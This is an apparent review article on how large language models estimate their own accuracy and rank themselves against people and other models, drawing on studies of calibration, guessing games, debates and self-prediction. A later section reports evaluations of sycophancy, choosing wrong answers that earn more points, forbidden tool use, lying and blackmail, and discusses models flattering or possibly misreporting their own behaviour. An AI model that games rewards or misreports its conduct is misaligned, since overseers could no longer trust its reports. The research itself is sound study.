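The AUROC here measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better, and it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

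Model A scores perfectly on the first two measures of error, but a user would have to choose at random which three answers to check. Model B is overconfident and has a large ECE, but a user who checked its three least confident answers would find all its mistakes.

Real models can resemble Model A. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 74 percent of medical questions correctly with an average confidence of 69.7 percent, a small underestimate. But its average confidence was only slightly higher when it was right (70.5 percent) than when it was wrong (67.4 percent). Across all 12 models tested, average confidence was 76.1 percent for right answers and 74.4 percent for wrong ones.

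### Estimates before and after answering

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, measured both abilities across five studies. In the first two, they had people and chatbots predict American football results and Oscar winners. The 502 people who predicted football games expected to get 58.7 percent right and got 60.6 percent. ChatGPT expected 67.1 percent and got 66.4 percent, while Google's Bard expected 65.7 percent and got 56.7 percent. On the Oscars, people and ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by about 0.6 out of nine, and Gemini's estimate of its score was exactly right on average. The chatbots made each set of predictions only 9 to 15 times, so these results are rough.

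In the other three studies, participants gave their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score twice, once after a short practice round and again after the main questions. In one study, they guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions whose answers were hard to look up, and in the last, they answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that were not online. Each question in the two trivia studies had only two possible answers. Each study had between 110 and 164 human participants, and the researchers ran each model 30 times on the sketches and 100 times on the trivia.

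| Task | Respondent | Mean score | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| | GPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| General trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
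| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| University trivia (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

People and models differed most clearly on the sketches. Guessing the sketches made people's estimates more accurate and GPT-4's much less accurate. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but estimated afterwards that it had recognised 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from cues they get while doing a task, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and that models lack these cues.

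People's advantage was less consistent in the trivia tasks. After the general trivia, people estimated they had got 9.7 questions right, fewer than the 11 they could expect from guessing, while both Claude models' estimates improved. After the university trivia, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved again but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's got slightly worse. Gemini's estimates became less accurate in all three tasks. Whether answering helps a model judge its score therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

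The estimates people made before answering also differ from AFCE estimates. Cash and colleagues' participants had seen only practice questions with feedback, whereas a model using AFCE reads the actual questions. To estimate well from practice questions, people need to know roughly how well they do at that kind of task. A model that reads the actual questions could also consider how hard each one looks.

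Answering might raise a model's confidence partly because models favour answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared to come from the user but as high as 60 percent when it appeared to come from the model.

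Before the general trivia, individual people misjudged their own scores by 3.5 questions on average, and GPT-4o by 3.4. GPT-4o almost always overestimated, whereas some people guessed too high and others too low. People's errors therefore largely cancelled out, and their average estimate was only 0.4 below their average score. Repeated runs of one model tend to repeat the same error, so averaging several estimates from GPT-4o would have done little to correct its overestimation.

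The models told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people did on the sketches, and three of the four did better than people on the general trivia. The sketches are the better test, because people got only 52 percent of the trivia questions right, barely more than by guessing. If they were mostly guessing, their confidence had little knowledge to reflect, so their AUROC of about 0.5 does not show that people are generally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even Gemini, which was far off about its total on the sketches, tended to give higher confidence to the few it recognised.

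### Controlling difficulty with life tables

Another problem with comparing different sets of questions is that the sets differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They found that most models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. But logic problems and science questions require different abilities, so these results alone cannot show that difficulty caused the difference.

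The researchers therefore built LifeEval, the age-at-death task, in which the same kind of question can be made easier or harder. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, and the permitted error is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official American life tables give the right probability:

P = Σ S_i × q_i

The sum runs over every age i within the permitted margin of the guess. S_i is the probability that someone of that sex who has reached the stated age will live to age i, and q_i is the probability that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest P any guess could achieve. For a man who has reached 80, a margin of 20 years makes the question easy, because nearly any sensible guess will be close enough. If the question gives only that the person is male and the margin is one year, even the best guess will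 probably be wrong.

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8 percent of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models were right between 53.0 and 54.5 percent of the time, but the models' confidence varied more. The five reasoning models gave an average confidence of 53.5 percent, slightly below their accuracy, and the other six averaged 66.5 percent. The correlation between confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

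Claude 3 Haiku was the most extreme case. Its confidence averaged 80 percent and barely changed as difficulty increased. Models like this one therefore contributed to the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found.

Michael and colleagues did not give LifeEval to people. Their claim that models are overconfident "like people" relies on earlier research with other questions, so the study cannot show whether the hard-easy effect is larger in models or in people. They also kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic problems from 230 to 86. If harder problems led to more unusable answers, the remaining problems would be easier than the original test. The researchers add that models may have seen the life tables in training, which could make them better calibrated on LifeEval than on other tasks.

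### Models released in 2026

Few studies directly compare people with the newest models. In one, *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some asked about moving objects or required precise arithmetic. Others asked for an exact word from a famous book, or for a fact that only someone on the spot could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

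Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing at random and always giving 25 percent confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had nearly identical scores, but the volunteer was apparently better at recognising which answers were likely to be right. Gemini got 82.7 percent of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5 percent. If each had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying their confidence from question to question lowered Gemini's score by about a quarter and the volunteer's by half. However, one volunteer cannot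 represent people in general.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger human sample, comparing 19 models with 1,667 adults at judging whether portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.8 percent right, compared with 88.5 percent for people in their twenties. The researchers describe the models' confidence as inflated in those tested in June 2026 and better in the leading models a month later, but largely uninformative about which answers were right.

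People who were more confident also tended to be more accurate, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.38. But people rated their confidence in a survey at the end, while models rated theirs for every image. The human correlation therefore doesn't show whether people know which of their own answers are right.

Other recent tests have no human comparison but show how much calibration can vary between tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models matched anonymous writing to descriptions of the writers. GPT-4o was right 25 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 86 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 64 percent, excluding 15 sessions in which it refused to answer. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90 percent confidence in almost all its answers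 to a different set of questions. In one condition, 123 such answers had an average confidence of 98.5 percent, but only 82.9 percent were right.

Newer models from different companies also differ widely in how well they judge their own accuracy on the same task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9 percent of the time, and its average confidence was 14.9 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5 percent of the time, but its average confidence was 43 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 also separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well. It gave a confidence of 25 percent or more to about a fifth of its answers, and 76 percent of those were right, compared with about 4 percent of the rest.

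## Do models place themselves above people and above other models?

In most studies of models' confidence, researchers asked models only about their own answers, so the results don't show how models place themselves relative to others. In two experiments from 2025, researchers studied placement without asking for scores. In one, models played a guessing game against imaginary humans or AI models, and their guesses showed how deeply they expected those opponents to reason. The models expected people to reason less deeply than AI models, but their expectations of people were fairly accurate. In the other, models debated one another and rated their own chances of winning. The debates are better evidence that models place themselves too high, although only relative to other models.

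### Guessing two-thirds of the average

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a well-known game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players therefore have to predict what the others will pick.

Suppose a player thinks the others will pick at random. She expects an average of 50, so she guesses two-thirds of that, about 33. If she thinks the others have worked this out too, she expects them to pick 33 and guesses 22. One more step takes her to 15. A player who takes k steps guesses

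guess = 50 × (2/3)^k

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used these levels to explain how people play. With unlimited steps, the guess falls to 0. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by picking something else.

It is also possible to work backwards from a guess. If a player is trying to win and is one of many, then

expected average = guess × 3/2

A guess of 20 therefore means that she expects the others to average 30.

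Kim wrote three versions of the prompt, which told the model it was playing against humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". The opponents were imaginary. Each model answered each version 50 times, explaining its reasoning before giving a number, for a total of 4,200 guesses. The table shows the median guesses of eight of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
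|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |

Kim classified 21 of the 28 models, including the first five in the table, as "self-aware", meaning that they adjusted their reasoning to the type of opponent. Kim makes no claim about consciousness. The typical model in this group guessed 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as the most rational, other AI models second and humans last, and warns that such models may discount what people tell them.

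### What people guess

A model that expects humans to average 30 underrates them only if they do better than that. Researchers have long run experiments with this game, so we can check how people actually do.

Nagel had 67 people play the two-thirds version in groups of 15 to 18. In *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Øvlisen (2009) reports a much larger experiment, with 19,196 participants, that he and Jean-Robert Tyran ran through the Danish newspaper *Politiken*. He also cites earlier newspaper contests, some with highly educated readers.

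| Players | Average guess | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's participants, first round | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| *Politiken* participants, first round | 32.4 | 21.6 |
| Earlier newspaper contests | 19 to 25 | 13 to 17 |
| What a guess of 20 implies | 30 | 20 |

The typical model's expectation falls within the range of real results. In the Danish contest, a guess of 20 would have missed the target by 1.6. About 12 percent of participants came within 2 of the target, so the typical model would have beaten nearly nine out of ten of them.

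The median guesses of the 21 models against humans ranged from 12.5 to 22, which implies that they expected people to average about 19 to 33. Even the highest of these guesses implies that people would reason more deeply than Nagel's participants did. Most of the models would have underrated the players in the earlier newspaper contests, but those players may have been unusually good at the game. People also guess lower with practice. When 1,625 of the Danish participants played again after seeing the first results, they averaged 21.7.

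The models may have been accurate because their training data described the game. It is a textbook example whose typical results are widely published, so a model could recall that people tend to guess around 22 to 33 without judging how people think. A version with an unusual fraction would help separate recall from judgement.

People also expect to out-think the average opponent. A person who guesses 22 assumes that the others will guess 33, reasoning one step less than she does. Øvlisen notes that in theories of this kind, players generally believe that they are the most sophisticated.

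The game measures how many steps of reasoning a player expects from others, which has little to do with how much physics or medicine they know. Reasoning further doesn't necessarily help, because a good player has to predict where other people will stop. About 2 percent of the Danish participants chose 0, the answer that game theory predicts for fully rational players, and missed the target by more than 21.

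### Models "like you"

Kim counted a model as "self-aware" only if it guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans, and its median guess was no higher against models "like you" than against other AI models. Kim's finding that all 21 of these models guessed lower against AI models than against humans therefore follows from how they were selected, and the statistical tests on this group are weak evidence about models in general.

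Two of the excluded models contradict the proposed ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans, but their median guesses rose again when the prompt described the opponents as similar to them. The median guess was on average 1.15 lower against similar models than against other AI models across the 21 selected models, but only 0.45 lower across all 28.

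Even within the selected group, the evidence that models place themselves above other AI models is limited. Kim writes that eight of the 21 had a lower median against similar models, although the appendix shows nine. The other 12 had a median of 0, the lowest possible value, against both. Kim also compares mean guesses, which were lower against similar models for 20 of the 21, but by less than one point for seven of these.

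A lower guess against similar models also may not mean what Kim suggests. It implies that the model predicts deeper reasoning from models like itself than from AI models in general. But a model that guesses 0 predicts that its opponents will guess 0 too, which puts it level with them. The model is never asked whether it would win.

If "AI models like you" means copies of the same model, the correct expected average is the model's own average guess. Claude Opus 4's median guess of 3.25 implies an expected average of 4.9, and its guesses averaged 4.8. GPT-4o's median guess of 11 implies an expected average of 16.5, but its guesses averaged 11.6, so it underestimated how deeply its copies would reason.

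Kim's data can also be used to check what the models expected of other AI models. If all 28 had played against one another, their guesses would have averaged 8.6, and the target would have been 5.8. The 12 models that typically guessed 0 would have been further from the target than the Claude 4 models that guessed 8 or 9. Those 12 expected too much of other models, though their expectations of people were about right. But the prompt does not specify which AI models are playing, and if the 12 had played only against one another, the average would have been 1.6 and 0 would have been a good guess.

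Two other details of the prompts could have lowered the guesses against AI. Kim's results section refers to "advanced" AI models, but the prompts printed in the methods section don't include that word. If the actual prompts did, it may have suggested stronger opponents. The prompts also don't state the number of players. With two players, the lower number always wins, so a model that interpreted the prompt as describing a single AI opponent should have picked 0, regardless of how well that opponent reasons.

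### Debates that only one side can win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found a way to detect overplacement without measuring anyone's ability. They held 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six policy proposals. In each debate, both models gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. They wrote each speech without seeing their opponent's speech for that round, but could read all speeches from earlier rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 percent.

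Exactly one side wins a debate, so

P(A wins) + P(B wins) = 100%

Each of the 60 debates has two debaters and one winner, so the models' ratings would average 50 percent if they were calibrated, whichever side won. A higher average means that the models overestimated themselves relative to their opponents.

The researchers also ran debates between two copies of the same model, so neither side could be the better debater. They told each model that its opponent was equally capable. In one variant, each side could see the other's ratings, and in another, the prompt gave the chance of winning as exactly 50 percent. The table shows the average ratings after each speech and how often both sides ended at 75 percent or higher.

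| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides at 75% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, public ratings | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| Copies, told 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |

By the end of the debates between different models, the average confidence rating was 33 points too high. A debater might sensibly become more confident after a weak reply from its opponent, but the opponent should then become less confident, so calibrated ratings would have averaged 50 throughout.

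Prasad and Nguyen describe high ratings on both sides as mathematically impossible. Although only one side can win, both can reasonably expect to if each has read only its own strong opening speech. Even later in the debate, neither had seen the other's latest speech. These differences in information should cancel out over many debates, however, so the averages are still evidence of overplacement.

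The variant in which the prompt gave the correct probability is less informative than it looks, because a model could reach 50 percent by repeating that number without assessing itself. The average opening rating was still 36 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 57 percent for GPT-4o-mini, so part of the apparent accuracy came from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average opening rating was below 50 percent in all three kinds of debate against its copy, even though Prasad and Nguyen write that all the models showed some systematic overconfidence.

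In another experiment, the researchers told models that their opponent was a highly skilled debater, though it was again a copy. The average opening rating was 63.9 percent, almost the same as when the prompt described an equally capable opponent. The description seemed to matter only later, when ratings rose by 6.7 points over the debate instead of 11.1. Asking models to consider why they would win and why the opponent could win limited the rise further, to about three points, from 67.0 to 70.1 percent.

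Some of the high opening ratings may reflect a tendency of models to give certain numbers. Prasad and Nguyen note that people tend to translate words such as "probably" into about 70 percent, which is close to the models' average. If a model gives roughly that answer whenever it is asked about its chances, its rating reveals little about how it judges the opponent. This tendency explains the increase during the debate less well.

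Human debaters also overplace themselves. In a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, which Prasad and Nguyen cite, American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 percent on average, about the same as models did when debating copies of themselves. The human ratings varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the opening ratings in debates between different models. Neither study had people debate models, so we can't tell from them how models would rate their chances against people.

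Prasad and Nguyen also could not establish which models were justified in their confidence, or whether the more confident models were better debaters. They asked six AI judges to decide the debates between different models, but the judges were unanimous in only 38 percent of the debates and picked the side opposing the proposal in 72 percent. They therefore do not base their main conclusions on these verdicts.

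### The same answer from the model and from the user

A model may become more confident during a debate because the transcript contains more and more of its own arguments. Prasad and Nguyen did not test this, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides some support for it, reporting a bias towards answers presented as the model's own rather than the user's.

The main experiment used six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For each question, the researchers placed each of the four options in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then measured the model's confidence that the option was correct. An answer is therefore the model's "own" if the conversation attributed it to the model, even if the model would have chosen a different one.

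The researchers measured confidence in three ways. They calculated the probability that the model would confirm the answer as true, asked it for a percentage, and had it choose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into a number. The table shows how many percentage points more confident models were when the answer appeared as their own.

| Measure | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
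|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 1.5 points with percentages and 2.5 with phrases, while for Qwen3-30B it was 35 and 46.

As in the debates, the models were overconfident. They were more overconfident when the answers appeared to be theirs. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The average total was between about 198 and 315 percent, depending on the measure, for answers attributed to the model, and between about 135 and 243 percent for answers attributed to the user.

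The prompts that asked for a percentage used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may explain a little of the difference. However, the effect also appeared with the other two measures. It also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without answer options, with average differences of roughly 8 to 20 points.

The paper suggests that a model implicitly trusts its own output, as if it would only have given an answer it was confident in. Models may instead be more sceptical of users, since someone who proposes an answer and asks how likely it is to be right may seem unsure. The experiment did not include answers attributed to another model or to an expert, so it cannot show whether models trusted themselves more or users less. Only lower trust in users would suggest that a model places itself above the person it is talking to.

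### Why the same model can rank itself below an expert

These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. In that earlier study, models predicted higher scores for an expert than for themselves, but Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o placed a randomly chosen person below themselves. The "humans" in Kim's game are closer to that randomly chosen person than to the expert.

GPT-4o took part in both experiments, and its guesses in the game implied that it expected humans to average 33 and other AI models 22.5. A model can believe both that physicists know more physics than it does and that most people don't think many steps ahead in a guessing game. Kim's prompt could be adapted to test how models place themselves relative to experts by describing the opponents as game theorists, who tend to guess closer to 0.

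The answer also depends on how the model is asked. A model predicting scores can give high ones to both itself and an expert, but when it predicts who will win a debate, raising its own chance lowers its opponent's. A model that habitually gives optimistic numbers could therefore predict 8 out of 10 for itself and 9 for an expert, which places it below the expert, but give itself a 75 percent chance of winning a debate against an equal.

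The models also had different information in the two situations. A model predicting an expert's score on science questions sees the questions and the word "expert". When a model rates its chances in a debate, it has just written a speech arguing that its side is right. This may be why telling models that they faced a highly skilled debater did not lower their opening ratings, but no one has compared the two situations using the same models and the same description of the other party.

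None of these experiments asked models directly what percentage of people they would outperform. Moore and Healy noted that direct comparisons produce larger errors in people. If the same is true of models, a model that predicts reasonable scores for itself and for laypeople could still give a poor answer when asked for its rank among them.

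## Are a model's statements about its own ability about that model?

A model can predict its own score accurately without using any information specific to itself. Similarly, a teacher can predict that a pupil they have never met will do better at addition than at calculus, because nearly everyone does. A model that predicts 8 out of 10 for itself may be basing that number on how easy the questions look, or on text about AI in its training data, and might give the same number for any other model.

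Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by asking models about AI in general instead of about themselves, and by having one model predict another's results. A model's predictions about itself are mostly about as accurate for other models. However, some models contain internal signals of whether they will answer correctly, and their stated estimates often don't reflect them.

### Labels, difficulty and privileged access

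A model's estimate of its own score could come from what it associates with the label "AI", just as its estimates for people may come from the words "expert" and "layperson". Such an estimate would hardly change if the questions were different.

The estimate could also come from how hard the questions look. A model may have learned that fewer models can answer questions about quantum mechanics than questions about photosynthesis. It would then predict different scores for different questions, but the same predictions would fit any model of similar ability.

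A third source would be privileged access, which is self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same information would lack. A model with privileged access should predict its own results better than another model can, even if the other model has learned from the first model's past results.

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer three sets of ten questions. They do equally well overall but have trouble with different sets.

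| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| B's score | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Either model's prediction from the label "AI" | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Either model's prediction from apparent difficulty | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A's prediction with perfect privileged access | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| B's prediction with perfect privileged access | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Predictions from apparent difficulty are off by only one question on average, so they could be useful without privileged access. They are wrong on sets 2 and 3, where the models differ. If B had also scored 8, 6 and 3, apparent difficulty and privileged access would lead to the same predictions, and comparing predictions with scores could not show which one the predictions came from.

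A self-model is whatever in a system lets it represent its own abilities and tendencies. It is superficial to the extent that labels and apparent difficulty are enough to explain the system's estimates of itself.

### Asking about "you" or about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had nine models from six companies predict their own behaviour. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning and counted each version as a separate model, for a total of twelve.

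The researchers used nine evaluations to measure how often a model behaved a certain way under different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. The others covered demographic bias, choosing a wrong answer that earned more points, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to human staff, lying under pressure, harmful acts such as blackmail, and accuracy on MMLU questions.

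For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored 0.

Even a perfect predictor would not reach 1, because the researchers measured each rate from a limited number of trials. They therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation anyone could expect given the random error in the measurements:

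ceiling = √reliability

Reliability is how closely two repetitions of the same measurement would agree. A reliability of 0.81 limits the expected correlation to 0.9. The researchers estimated reliability by simulation and left out combinations of model and evaluation where it was below 0.5, because a low correlation there would mean little.

The table gives the average correlation over the evaluations and, separately, the correlation for accuracy on MMLU subjects. The two rows that use past rates cover only eight evaluations.

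| Prediction | Average | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| About AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| About itself, from its own past rates | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| An outside model's prediction, from the same past rates | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| About itself, from the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| About AI agents in general, from the exact test items | +0.28 | +0.40 |
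| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact test items | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured rates | +0.53 | +0.83 |

When models had only a description, their predictions about themselves were nearly useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but their predictions were just as good when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be due to chance.

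The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. This comparison favours the other models, because averaging cancels out some of their errors. A fairer test compares each model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of each other model. The average correlation was +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with the others', so models had almost no advantage in predicting themselves.

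The models also showed no sign of privileged access when given past records. Six of them each read the records of all six, and their predictions were about as good for themselves (+0.24) as for the others (+0.25).

One small exception is that predictions from the exact items still carried some extra information, with a correlation of +0.12, after the researchers accounted for other models' measured behaviour. This information came mainly from the evaluations of bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could have obtained it by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself.

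Asking about "you" did clearly change the level of the predictions. In six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar call this a flattering bias, and note that they added the analysis after seeing the test results.

A flattering prediction can be the more accurate one. In the evaluation where wrong answers earned more points, models given only a description underestimated their own rate by 2 percentage points, but their predictions for AI in general were 31 percentage points above that rate.

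The three largest models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller models. When models predicted their own performance from a description, the largest models' correlation was only 0.02 higher across the four evaluations compared, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. This result is consistent with either no improvement or a modest one. Across all twelve versions, those with higher MMLU accuracy tended to predict their own performance better from a description, but the trend was not statistically significant.

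### Predicting accuracy by subject

The MMLU evaluation, which Blandfort and Pawar call Capability, is the closest of the nine to a test of expertise. Models answered 20 questions in each of 57 subjects, and the final test covered 23 of these subjects. When predicting from the exact items, a model read each question and estimated its chance of answering correctly. The researchers then averaged the estimates for each subject. This resembles answer-free confidence estimation (AFCE), but with one question at a time.

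The correlation was +0.43 for models' predictions about themselves and +0.40 for those about AI agents in general. It would be easy to conclude that models know nothing in particular about their own expertise, but there was very little for them to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a model's results is specific to that model with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

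Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the noise ceiling. On MMLU, the other models' results predict a model's accuracy almost as well as the noise allows. A ratio r_pool/c of 0.98 gives 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04, which is about the share the researchers found. The share was about 0.97 in the evaluation of whether models break an airline's rules.

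The same subjects are hard for nearly all models, as if A and B in the earlier example had both scored 8, 6 and 3. A model with complete self-knowledge would therefore make nearly the same predictions as one that knew only which subjects are hard for AI. This makes the lack of a difference between +0.43 and +0.40 weak evidence against models having privileged access to their own expertise.

The result is better evidence about how well models judge difficulty than about how well they know themselves. Other models' actual results correlated at +0.83 with a model's accuracy, so most of the pattern in its accuracy could be predicted without any self-knowledge. The models' own predictions captured only part of that pattern.

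Averaging over subjects may also hide differences between models. Two models can each get 15 of 20 physics questions right but miss different ones. With only 20 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 80 percent will also often score 9 points above or below that by chance. The test could therefore easily miss a modest strength or weakness in one subject.

Correlation doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the average error. Given only a description, models underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points, and their predictions for AI agents in general were another 7 points lower. When they saw the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points, and their predictions for AI in general were only 2 points lower than those for themselves. Naming the model therefore raised predictions of accuracy, although it lowered predictions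 of harmful behaviour.

If "capable AI agents" means models like those in the study, the average model should predict no difference between itself and the others. The predicted leads of 7 and 2 points would then be overplacement. But a model could reasonably take the phrase to include weaker systems.

The researchers also asked six models to predict the results of the others, identified by name. Given a description of MMLU subjects, the models predicted their own results (+0.16) about as well as they predicted the others' (+0.15). All five other models predicted Llama-3.3-70B's results better than it predicted its own.

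In the subjects used to develop the methods, models shown the exact questions predicted their own results better (a correlation of +0.41) than those of other models (+0.21), but this advantage almost disappeared in the final test. In the development subjects, a model's predictions about another model also matched the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than those of the model named in the prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that reading a question triggers some of the processing a model would use to answer it, and that this affects its prediction whichever model the prediction is about.

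If this explanation is right, a model's estimate for an expert or a layperson could also partly reflect how the model itself responds to the questions. The effect is probably limited, because Li and colleagues found only a weak link between models' ratings of how difficult questions are for students and the models' own errors.

### Were the questions badly put?

Models might know more about themselves than these questions brought out. Blandfort and Pawar tested several versions of this objection.

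Unstable answers were not the problem, since the two halves agreed closely when the researchers split repeated predictions in half, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95. The choice of settings was not the problem either, since choosing the best prompt for each model after seeing the results would have raised the correlation for plain self-reports by only 0.07 on average.

A model that reads a vague description might imagine situations different from those in the test. Showing it the exact items removes this problem for evaluations with a single question and answer, but typical correlations still reached only 27 percent of the noise ceiling. In longer tasks, a model saw only how the situation began, so it may have failed to predict what would happen next.

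Models might also avoid admitting bad behaviour. To test this, the researchers borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive topics, in which respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing answers to lists with and without the sensitive item shows roughly how often it applies, without anyone having to admit to it directly. The resulting predictions had zero correlation with behaviour. Using informal language and reassuring models that this behaviour is common helped one model in one evaluation, but not the others.

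Alternatively, the word "you" in the description may have led models to answer about themselves even when the final question was about AI in general. When Blandfort and Pawar removed "you", predictions from the exact items were about as accurate as before.

Asking models to choose which of two situations was more likely to make them act in a certain way did help, raising the average correlation from +0.04 to +0.22. Plain self-reports therefore understate what models can predict about their behaviour. But asking about AI in general also gave better results than plain self-reports, so the extra information may not be specific to the individual model.

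These controls make bad questions a less convincing explanation. However, most of the controls used only the six smaller models, and many concern behaviour that a model might deliberately misreport. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish such misreporting from ignorance. A model has less obvious reason to misreport a weakness in chemistry, yet the models' plain predictions for MMLU subjects were almost as poor as those for harmful behaviour.

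### Training models to predict right answers

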